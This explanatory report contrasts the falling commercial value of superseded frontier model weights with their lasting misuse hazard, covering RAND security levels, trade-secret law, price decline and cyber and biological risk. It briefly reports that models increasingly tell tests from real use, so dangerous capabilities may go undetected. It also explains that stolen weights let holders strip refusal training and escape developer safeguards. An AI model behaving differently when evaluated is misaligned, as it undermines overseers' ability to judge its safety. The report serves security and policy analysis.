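# Superseded frontier AI model weights: falling commercial value and lasting misuse hazard

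## Model weights and the two reasons for protecting them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it. Companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at their release, therefore guard the weights against theft. These companies also replace their models often. A model is superseded once its developer has released a more capable successor, whether or not the older model is still on sale. The company earns less and less from a superseded model's weights, but the model can still do everything it could do at launch.

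OpenAI released GPT-4 as its flagship model in March 2023. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), gives a reported training cost of $78 million and cites an estimate that the weights fill terabytes of storage. A rival who stole the weights that spring would have saved much of the training cost and acquired a product that few companies could match. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released several more capable models, so the same theft would have brought a rival far less. But a stored copy of the launch version would be unchanged, and if it could help somebody write malware in 2023, it could still do so in 2025.

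GPT-4 may not have been dangerous enough for this to matter much, but the risk from later models is harder to dismiss. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Frontier developers have since released more capable models, so the same doubt now applies to superseded models.

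### What a copy gives its holder

A frontier model costs far more to make than to run. A developer needs huge amounts of computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how to produce the weights. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture. RAND put the cost of running a model like GPT-4 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The reported training cost would cover more than 15 trillion tokens of output at that price.

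*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of the techniques behind AI models (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training method is valuable only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A weight file, by contrast, offers "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research.

Most of the safeguards that customers encounter run on the developer's systems and are not part of the weights file. Anthropic's (2026) page on its Responsible Scaling Policy includes an October 2024 plan with four layers of these safeguards: control over who gets access and on what terms, real-time classifiers (smaller models that screen prompts and answers), slower and more thorough classifiers that look for threats afterwards, and a team that responds to jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions. If someone runs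 a private copy of the model, no classifier screens their prompts, and the developer has no account to suspend and no way to install a patch.

One safeguard, the model's training to refuse harmful requests, does leave with the weights, but a determined owner can remove it. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort on AI security, considers the removal of safety training a much more damaging result of theft than the lost intellectual property (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of new data, can alter a model's behaviour at minimal cost and effort. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safety training by accident. An estimate of a model's misuse hazard, the harm people could do if they held its weights, therefore has to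 assume that its refusals have been removed, and the product's safe behaviour on the developer's own website is weak evidence about that hazard.

### The life of a model

A model's weights can be stolen before training is finished. During training, developers save intermediate versions, or checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure, and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes each checkpoint as also "a portable copy of the model". Staff then test the model, fine-tune it and use it for the company's own tasks. At launch, the company gives customers access, usually through an API, an interface that sends prompts to the developer's servers and returns answers while the weights stay on those servers. Some customers instead run the model on their own premises, which puts a copy of the weights outside the developer's facilities.

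A model is superseded when its developer releases a more capable one. The older model may stay on sale for a time. Once the developer stops offering it to customers, the model is retired, and the developer has to store, delete or publish the weights.

RAND designed its security measures around five settings in which a model is in use: training, research, internal deployment, public API and on-premises deployment. The list does not include archival storage. But RAND defines a frontier model by its standing at the time of development, so a retired flagship model is still one of the models the measures are meant to protect. Copies also tend to accumulate as a model ages. By retirement there may be copies in several of the five settings, and RAND warns that thieves can steal the weights from one poorly secured copy even when security is comprehensive everywhere else.

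Retirement does make a model's weights easier to isolate. RAND assumes that a frontier model must be constantly available online, and names this as a serious constraint on how far a company can isolate it. Customers no longer use a retired model, so its developer can disconnect the weights from every network with little disruption for customers.

Publication is the only ending that gives other people the weights. An open-weight release lets anyone download them, and it has "no undo button", in the words of Özcan and colleagues, because people can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, although Meta's licence forbade it. They also note that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, because monitoring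 afterwards is so difficult. A leak has the same effect as a release. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND observes that securing particular copies no longer has any value once the weights are public.

### Five levels of security

The usual measure of how well a file is guarded comes from the same 2024 report, in which RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. A system at one of the first four levels can probably withstand a certain class of attacker. SL5 has a weaker definition, under which one could plausibly claim that the system would thwart most attacks by its class of attacker. RAND described each class by the people, time and money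 behind a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint those descriptions unchanged.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
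| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with good access | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
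| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative. Some measures rely on the weights file being large. If hardware limits transfers out of a store to one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice.

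Companies must decide what protection each model needs, because RAND's levels do not specify this. They do so by setting up protection tiers. A protection tier is a class of assets that must all receive a stated level of security. Moving an asset to a lower tier is called a downgrade.

Downgrades are tempting because the higher levels are expensive and inconvenient. SL1 and SL2 are largely good ordinary practice. At SL3 a company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and monitor its own staff, and RAND found that SL4 demands significantly greater sacrifices of productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. SL5 raises the dollar cost by at least an order of magnitude. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions in funding (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The SL5 Task Force,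 a non-profit effort that Thiergart co-leads, has drafted a standard for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would cut the whole development network off from the outside world and keep the weights in still more isolated enclaves, each in a single building. Large transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

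How much security these measures provide is a matter of judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Few companies had reached the disputed levels by May 2025, when Thiergart's personal estimate was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3.

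The five levels have not been rewritten in the two years since. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed them WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for algorithmic know-how, and described their work as extending the older framework. That month a workshop agenda from the US standards agency NIST (2026) also listed a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard". More importantly, RAND has reversed its 2024 judgment that SL5 was out of reach, for finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can build SL5 facilities for running them today, with proven technologies, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A superseded model fits those limits better than a flagship does, since its developer has mostly stopped changing it.

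### Why the two reasons part company

A company may protect model weights for a commercial reason, because rivals would profit from having them, or for a safety reason, because their misuse would harm the public. RAND treats the commercial reason as having always existed and the safety reason as newer, prompted by concern that future models could matter for national security.

At launch, it makes little practical difference whether a company is protecting a model's commercial value or preventing its misuse. SL3 is meant to stop a class of attacker that includes industrial spies, criminal gangs and terrorist organisations, so a company that secures its flagship against the spies has also secured it against the others. As the model ages, the spies lose interest at a rate that depends on how fast its successors erode its market value. A terrorist group's interest depends instead on what the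 model can do.

The commercial and safety reasons for protecting weights can diverge as a model ages, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer can guard a model for a year in either of two ways. The cheaper costs $10 million and leaves a 10% chance of theft, while the stricter costs $40 million and leaves a 1% chance. The stricter option costs $30 million more and cuts the chance of theft by nine percentage points, so it is worth buying if a theft would do more than about $333 million of damage. Suppose that at launch a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and do the public $1 billion of expected harm. Either figure alone justifies the stricter option. Two years later, a theft would cost the developer only $50 million. The stricter option would then save the developer $4.5 million in expected losses for an extra $30 million, so it is no longer worth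 buying on commercial grounds. If the expected harm to the public is still $1 billion, the safety reason for the stricter option is as strong as it was at launch.

The developer would choose correctly if it had to pay for the public harm, but it mostly doesn't. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the damage that a compromise could do, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. If the developer in the example bore 5% of the public harm, its total stake two years on would be $100 million, far below the threshold. Nevo's argument applies to new models too, so even at launch a company may choose less security than the public would want. Much of that shortfall is hard to see while the model is new, because the company also has a commercial reason to protect the weights.

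Two of the assumptions matter a good deal. The first is that protecting the old model costs $30 million. If the developer has already built secure storage for the successor and can keep the old file there for an extra $3 million, the commercial reason, worth $4.5 million, is enough by itself to justify keeping it there. The pressure to downgrade therefore depends on how much the old model adds to the cost of security, and it will be strongest where strict security hinders people who still use the model. The second assumption is that the public harm stays constant. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that the cost of reproducing a frontier capability tends to fall over time. The harm may well shrink as a result, because a stolen file adds little once the thief could get the same help elsewhere. For a model that never had a dangerous capability, the safety reason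 was weak from the start, so a downgrade is sensible.

The same calculation applies to publishing the weights. If a theft would cost the developer less than about $11 million, even the cheaper form of protection costs more than it saves, and publishing the weights is cheaper than protecting them. Deleting them would save the same money, but the developer would lose the model, so any benefit it expects from a release could lead it to publish instead. For the public, a release replaces a 10% chance that one thief has the weights with the certainty that anyone can get them.

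## How a model loses commercial value after its successor ships

A developer's own customers are usually the first to abandon an old model. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports from the filing that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. This figure is an imperfect measure of how fast customers leave older models, because Anthropic is growing quickly, so an older model's share of revenue can shrink while its sales hold steady. The company also moves customers to newer models itself by withdrawing old ones and recommending replacements. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 provide more direct evidence of falling demand, announcing the withdrawal of o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as part of a clear-out of older models with limited usage.

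Rivals also catch up with what the old model could do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones, and PitchBook's investment analysis *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. Customers who don't need the newest model then have cheaper choices. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good. Some customers have already switched. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to models from many developers, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

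A rival with an equally good model does not win all the customers at once. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to the tools around the models, not their capability.

### How fast the price falls

Once several suppliers offer the same capability, they compete on price. Mozilla tracked the lowest list price at which a customer could buy the output of a model about as capable as GPT-4, and found that it fell about 60-fold in 45 months. If the price fell at a steady rate, it is easy to work out how long it took to halve. Sixty is 2 multiplied by itself about 5.91 times, so the price halved 5.91 times in 45 months, or once every 7.6 months. After *t* months, the price is

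starting price × 2^(−*t*/7.6).

After 18 months this gives about 19% of the starting price. Output that cost $10 at the start would cost about $1.94.

The steady rate of decline is a simplification, and prices can also rise. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla records as the first rise in an open model's list price. If the total fall had been 20-fold instead of 60-fold, the halving time would be 10.4 months and the price after 18 months would be 30% of the original. The price of a more demanding capability than GPT-4's may also fall at a different rate.

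Price is only a proxy for the value of a particular set of weights. Mozilla's series follows the cheapest model of a given ability, which need not be the old model and may be far cheaper to run than the one whose weights the holder has. In an invented example, a model sells at launch for $10 per million tokens and costs $3 to run, a margin of $7. Eighteen months later the market price is $1.94. Even if better hardware has halved the running cost to $1.50, the margin is now 44 cents. The price has fallen by 81% and the margin by 94%.

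However, lower prices attract more use, and customers who are slow to switch may keep paying more than the lowest price on the market. For a thief who wants the model for their own use, its value depends on what it would cost to build or buy an equally good one, rather than on the price per token. That cost is close to nothing if an equally good model is free.

Still, the halving time gives a rough idea of how soon the commercial reason for strict security might lapse. In the earlier invented example, the developer's loss from a theft started at $1 billion, and the stricter protection paid for itself as long as that loss stayed above about $333 million. If the loss shrank in step with the price, it would fall to that level after 12 months. After a little over four years, it would reach $11 million, where even the cheaper protection stops paying for itself.

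### The cost of keeping an old model on sale

A developer may have reason to withdraw an old model that still has paying customers. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly linearly with the number of models served. Ten models therefore cost about ten times as much to keep available as one, even if nearly all customers use the newest two. A model with few users also takes up chips that the developer could use for the successor. So it can make sense to withdraw a model that covers its own running costs if a newer one would earn more on the same hardware.

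Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. OpenAI gave its customers different reasons for a round of shutdowns in 2026. In an email reproduced on its developer forum under the title *Deprecation notice*, it cited improving reliability and making it simpler to choose a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the dates on which models leave their standard APIs, and most model names include the version's date. The table gives service lives calculated from the schedules published by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Dates from 11 December 2026 onwards are scheduled.

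| Model | Date in the model's name | End of standard API service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
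| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |

The date in a model's name can be slightly earlier than its release. Opus 3 has a February date in its name, for example, but Anthropic released it in March.

Service lives seem to be getting shorter. Opus 3 lasted 22 months, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 lasted about a year each. At OpenAI, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 will have lasted little more than half as long as the GPT-4o version in the table. The sample is small, and model size also matters: Haiku 3, a small and cheap model, outlasted the much larger Opus 3. GPT-4.5, an expensive model that never left preview, had the shortest life. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 and set its API shutdown for mid-July, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves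 forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*, although it stayed in ChatGPT much longer.

Models now stay on sale for longer after their successors ship than before. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 after about three months, so GPT-5 will have been the older model for 13 of its 16 months in service. Opus 4 was Anthropic's newest Opus for less than three months and stayed on sale for another ten.

Retirement dates lag behind the loss of value, partly because developers have to give customers notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models, and Anthropic at least 60 days. Commercial use can also continue after the published date. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a model it has shut down. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms, so a model can still bring in revenue there after Anthropic has withdrawn it.

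Share prospectuses describe the same pressures in general terms. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, warns investors in its *S-1/A*, filed in 2026, about "rapid and disruptive technological change" and frequent new products, and says competition could force down the prices of its AI products. It also lists model weights among the "valuable intellectual property" that attackers might compromise, and does not distinguish current weights from older ones in that passage. Companies have a legal motive to list every possible risk, so these warnings are weak evidence of how fast any model loses value. The revenue share that Azhar reports is much better evidence.

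### What value remains

Some users prefer an old model to its successors. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to API customers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that many users and researchers found the model's character particularly compelling. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a passionate campaign to save GPT-4o. Neither company has said how much such users are worth, but if they were worth a great deal, the models would probably have stayed on general sale.

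Business customers' reasons to stay with an old model are more practical. A company that built its software around one model has to test the replacement before switching, and OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models' outputs, speed and cost. Customers who paid to fine-tune an old model lose more, because OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned versions together with the original.

Loyalty to an AI product does not necessarily keep its older models valuable. PitchBook argues that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is so deeply embedded in customers' systems that a better rival model would not displace it. That protects Anthropic's revenue but adds very little value to the old weights, because customers tied to Claude Code can still move to the newest Claude.

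An old model can also help to make a new one. A developer can continue training the old weights, which costs far less than starting again, or train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have little need to do either with an old model, since their newer models work better for both. A rival further behind might gain a lot. It could try to distil a model through the public API, a risk that SpaceX warns investors about, but the model's developer can detect this and close the account. Anthropic says that it has reduced the rate of distillation by more than 90%. As distillation through the API gets harder, stolen weights become more attractive. Their holder can generate as much training material as its chips allow, and can see the probability that the model assigned to every possible next token, not just the text it produced.

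An old model's weights may also expose secrets of the current flagship. The weights are stored as large arrays, and an engineer can often work out from the number and shapes of these arrays how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how it divides work among its parts. If the successor uses the same architecture, a rival could learn much of it from the old weights. The weights would not reveal the training data or most of the training method.

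This part of the value does not follow the price of tokens. It lasts until the developer abandons the design, the developer publishes it, or rivals arrive at it independently. A developer might therefore have a sound commercial reason to guard a model that has earned nothing for a year, and sales are a poor guide to what a theft would cost. In the invented example, suppose that two years after launch a theft would cost $50 million in lost sales and also reveal a design worth another $300 million. The total of $350 million is just above the $333 million threshold, so the stricter protection would still pay for itself.

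### When old weights stop being a trade secret

In the United States, trade-secret law most directly protects secret weights as commercial property. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a stolen trade secret can sue, but must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The owner must also show that the information has "independent economic value, actual or potential" because other people who could profit from it neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. Most states have similar laws based on a model text, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

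A new flagship's weights easily meet the economic-value requirement for trade-secret protection, but superseded weights may eventually fail it. In *Fox Sports Net North v. Minnesota Twins* (2003), a federal appeals court applying Minnesota's trade-secret law held that obsolete information cannot support a trade-secret claim because it has no economic value. The case did not involve AI, but lawyers for someone who stole an old model's weights could make the same argument.

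A retired model's weights would probably still qualify as a trade secret in most cases, at least for the first few years. A trade secret must have some actual or potential value, but it need not keep its original value, so a fall to 19% of the launch price would not disqualify it. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act also deliberately omits an older requirement that the secret be in continuous use in a business. A retired model can therefore qualify if a rival could distil it or learn the current flagship's design from it, or if the developer might plausibly put it back on sale. The claim is weakest for a model that free open-weight models have matched and whose design is either public or abandoned. Releasing the weights openly ends the claim, because they are then no longer secret.

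If old weights did fail the test, their developer would lose the right to sue under trade-secret law, and federal prosecutors, who use the same definition, would lose the charge of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors could still charge an intruder under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits breaking into computers, and the developer could still sue an employee who broke a confidentiality agreement. But these options mainly target the person who took the file. Trade-secret law also covers people who acquire a copy knowing it was stolen, and for a dangerous model those people may matter more than the thief.

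The requirement of reasonable measures gives developers some incentive to keep guarding old weights, since a company that leaves them exposed may forfeit its trade secret claim. The incentive is weak for an ageing model, because courts judge what is reasonable partly by the secret's worth and so expect less protection as its value falls. Neither part of the definition covers harm to the public. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might not count as a trade secret if no business would pay for it, while a harmless model with a valuable design would.

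## How the misuse hazard of fixed weights changes over time

In the invented example of a developer choosing between two levels of protection, the expected harm to the public stayed at $1 billion for two years while the commercial loss fell. In reality, the harm would change too. The weights file stays the same, but over the years more people become able to run it, they find better ways to use it, and the defences against misuse change. Depending on the kind of misuse, an old model can become more dangerous than it was at launch or lose most of its danger.

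### An expression for expected harm

Suppose that a model's weights have leaked or that its developer has published them. The expected harm in a given year is roughly

H = N × s × u × h × d,

where

- N is the number of people able to obtain and run the model;
- s is the share of them who would try to do harm with it;
- u is the uplift, the amount by which the model raises each of those people's chance of success compared with their other means;
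- h is the harm done by each success;
- d is the share of otherwise successful attempts that defences fail to stop.

While the developer still has the only copies, the hazard is H multiplied by the chance that a copy gets out. How it gets out also matters because it determines N. If a criminal group steals the weights and keeps them to itself, N is the handful of people in that group, but if the developer publishes them, N is everyone with a suitable computer.

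H is a yearly figure, but a thief can keep a copy indefinitely. The expected harm from a theft today is the sum of H over every year somebody might use the copy, including later years when it is cheaper to run. A developer that looks only at the present year will underestimate the hazard of any model whose H is rising.

| Factor | What raises it over time | What lowers it over time |
|---|---|---|
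| People able to run the model (N) | Cheaper hardware, smaller compressed copies, easier software | Very little, once copies are public |
| Share who would try (s) | Communities that share advice and encouragement | Criminal penalties, more attractive tools elsewhere |
| Uplift (u) | Better elicitation, added tools | Equally good help from other sources |
| Harm per success (h) | Heavier dependence on vulnerable systems | Vaccines, backups, faster recovery |
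| Share that defences miss (d) | Attackers learning to evade the defences | Patched software, screening of DNA orders, better detection |

Using averages can give misleading results, because the people who gain access later may differ from those who had it first. Cheaper hardware mostly adds hobbyists, so it can double N while barely changing H. A new technique that helps one well-funded group could raise H a great deal without changing N. Calculating H separately for each kind of attacker and adding the results is safer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing attackers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang wrote the scheme mainly for developers considering an open-weight release, but it applies equally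 well to stolen weights.

### What raises the hazard

Cheaper hardware is the most predictable of the forces that increase the misuse hazard of fixed weights. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that rate, a machine that costs $40,000 when a model launches would cost about $10,000 four years later, and a small group or a private individual could then afford to run the same weights.

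Compression has a similar effect. Engineers can store each weight with fewer bits, though this usually lowers the model's quality. Going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts both the file size and the memory the model needs to about a quarter. Compression can also weaken a limit on how fast data can leave the system where the weights are stored, because a thief who managed to compress the file there first could copy it out in about a quarter of the time.

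Uplift is harder to predict. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in AI capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power before it answers. Someone who holds an old model's weights can apply many of these techniques to it, and can also connect it to software that lets it search the web, run code and check its own work. A model that predates these methods may therefore be capable of more than its developer saw at launch. How much more is unclear, because most of the published gains come from new models, and an old model may lack the knowledge or skill that the techniques build on.

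The original estimate of uplift may also have been too low. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Conversely, a developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger may later find that the danger never existed. A launch assessment is good evidence of what testers could get the model to do with that year's methods, but weaker evidence of what someone could get it to do five years later.

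### What lowers the hazard

Defences can improve without anybody recovering the weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. In the expression above, that means lowering h or d without changing N. A software company does this when it fixes a flaw, and a DNA synthesis firm does it when it checks orders for dangerous sequences. Pilz and colleagues point out that DNA screening and controls on laboratory equipment could stop an attacker even after the necessary knowledge is widely available. Such measures work against every model at once, including models that nobody knows have leaked.

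When someone runs a private copy of a model, nobody screens the prompts, so authorities have to detect misuse later, from signs such as an order for materials, a network intrusion or an unusual cluster of illness.

Stronger models can also help defenders. By the time an old model leaks, its developer usually has a better one and can use it to look for weaknesses that the old model might find. Pilz and colleagues list some practical obstacles. Cyber defences may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a human decision. Developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them.

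The uplift from a set of weights also falls to zero once a free model gives attackers the same help. Those weights then pose no additional hazard, although the public is no safer than before.

### Diffusion and the adaptation buffer

Pilz and colleagues studied what happens to dangerous capabilities as AI becomes cheaper to develop. In their model, an investment *i* buys computing power *f*ₕ(*i*), which yields an AI model with performance *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Better chips improve *f*ₕ, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. As these functions improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect).

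They conclude that a dangerous capability will usually appear first in a model from a large developer, then spread to smaller companies and finally to individuals. By then, the large developers will have stronger models that they can use for defence. The conclusion is weaker in fields that reach a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful, because the leaders stop pulling away while everyone else catches up. It is also weaker in fields that favour the attacker.

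The model concerns the cost of training, but someone who already has the weights does not have to train anything. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms halved the computing needed for an image-recognition task about every nine months. Over four years, cheaper hardware alone would cut the cost of running a fixed weights file to a quarter. The cost of training an equally good model would fall by a factor of about 160 (4 × 2^(48/9)), because training would benefit from both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. A training run that cost $100 million at launch would then cost roughly $620,000.

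Language models may not follow the image-recognition trend, but if they come close, stolen weights save a well-funded attacker much less money after four years than at launch. The weights stay useful for longer to people who can afford a $10,000 machine but not a $620,000 training run. These people depend on someone else to steal or publish a capable model. As the cost of training falls, more developers can make one, and any one of them could give these people access by publishing it.

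Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government trying to keep a fixed AI capability out of terrorists' hands has to watch more people every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. If it wants to control only the most advanced AI at any time, it can concentrate on a few very expensive projects. Toner compares the first task to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion for the traces in the soil. She thinks trying to hold back such a capability indefinitely would fail and damage freedom.

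Toner proposes that governments and companies instead use the delay between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She also supports better forecasting and limited efforts to delay a capability's spread, because both lengthen the buffer.

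Her argument supports strict protection of superseded weights for a limited period. It also shows why supersession is a poor sign that the period has ended. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, and Mozilla more recently put the lag at about four months. GPT-5.1 came out about three months after GPT-5. A flagship model can therefore be superseded before any open-weight model matches it, and a leak of its weights at that point would cut the buffer short. These lags describe general capability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter.

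A buffer protects people only if somebody uses it to prepare, and a gap of four months is very short for a programme that has to reach every hospital and power company. Toner concedes that the time may be too short or the preparations too difficult. She also mentions that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer for that capability, because the weights would already be widely available before anyone knew they were dangerous. A developer thinking of publishing an old model has to consider what people may later learn to do with it, as well as what it can do now.

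### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Ordinary software maintenance removes some of an old model's danger. Cyberattacks usually depend on a flaw in the target's software, and a model's knowledge of that flaw is useless against a target that has installed the fix. Fixes spread slowly and unevenly because many organisations put off updates and some equipment cannot take them. Attackers can also look for targets that have not updated.

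An old model may also be able to find flaws that nobody knew about when its training ended. Programmers keep writing new code, so this skill does not go out of date the way a list of known flaws does. Defenders can search the same code with newer and better models, but it is uncertain whether they will stay ahead of attackers. Zhang points out that an attacker needs one success, while a defender has to guard every way in and may not trust AI tools enough to install them in critical systems. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

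That poll is about AI in general. A single old model is in a worse position, because its developer has stopped improving it while defenders' tools keep getting better. Its cyber hazard will probably fall over time unless new elicitation methods offset this. How fast it falls will depend heavily on the organisations that are slowest to update.

Biological weapons are different because their target is the human body, which barely changes over the life of a model. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen when it was released, the same help would probably still work ten years later. Stronger models may not offer much defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. The hazard falls mainly when people screen DNA orders, control equipment, stockpile protective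 gear or prepare to produce vaccines quickly. These measures require public money and political agreement. If they were not in place, cheaper hardware and better elicitation would increase the hazard.

An attacker also needs materials, a place to work and practical skill. Model weights cannot fully supply these, so they may help an attacker only a little, but developers have trouble establishing how much. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, now superseded, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

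This example shows how one model's hazard could fall in one domain and rise in the other. All the numbers are invented. The model's weights leak widely at launch, and the table gives each factor for the first year and the fifth.

| Invented figures | Cyber, at launch | Cyber, four years on | Biology, at launch | Biology, four years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to run the model | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
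| Share who would try | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Uplift, in percentage points | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share that defences miss | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $2 million | $5 million | $32 million |

In both domains, cheaper hardware has quadrupled the number of people who can run the model. In cyber, attackers can now get much of the same help from free tools, which halves the model's uplift, and better patching has cut the share of attacks that get through from 50% to 10%. Overall, the cyber hazard has fallen by 60% since launch. In biology, nobody has published an equally helpful model, better elicitation has doubled the uplift, and DNA screening has improved only a little, so the hazard is more than six times what it was at launch.

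The results are sensitive to the assumptions about defence. If cyber defences still missed 25% of attacks after four years, the cyber hazard would be back at its starting value of $5 million. To hold the biological hazard at $5 million, defences would have to reduce the share of attacks they miss from 50% to about 6%. A developer that averaged the two domains, or looked only at cyber because more data are available, would misjudge the biological hazard.

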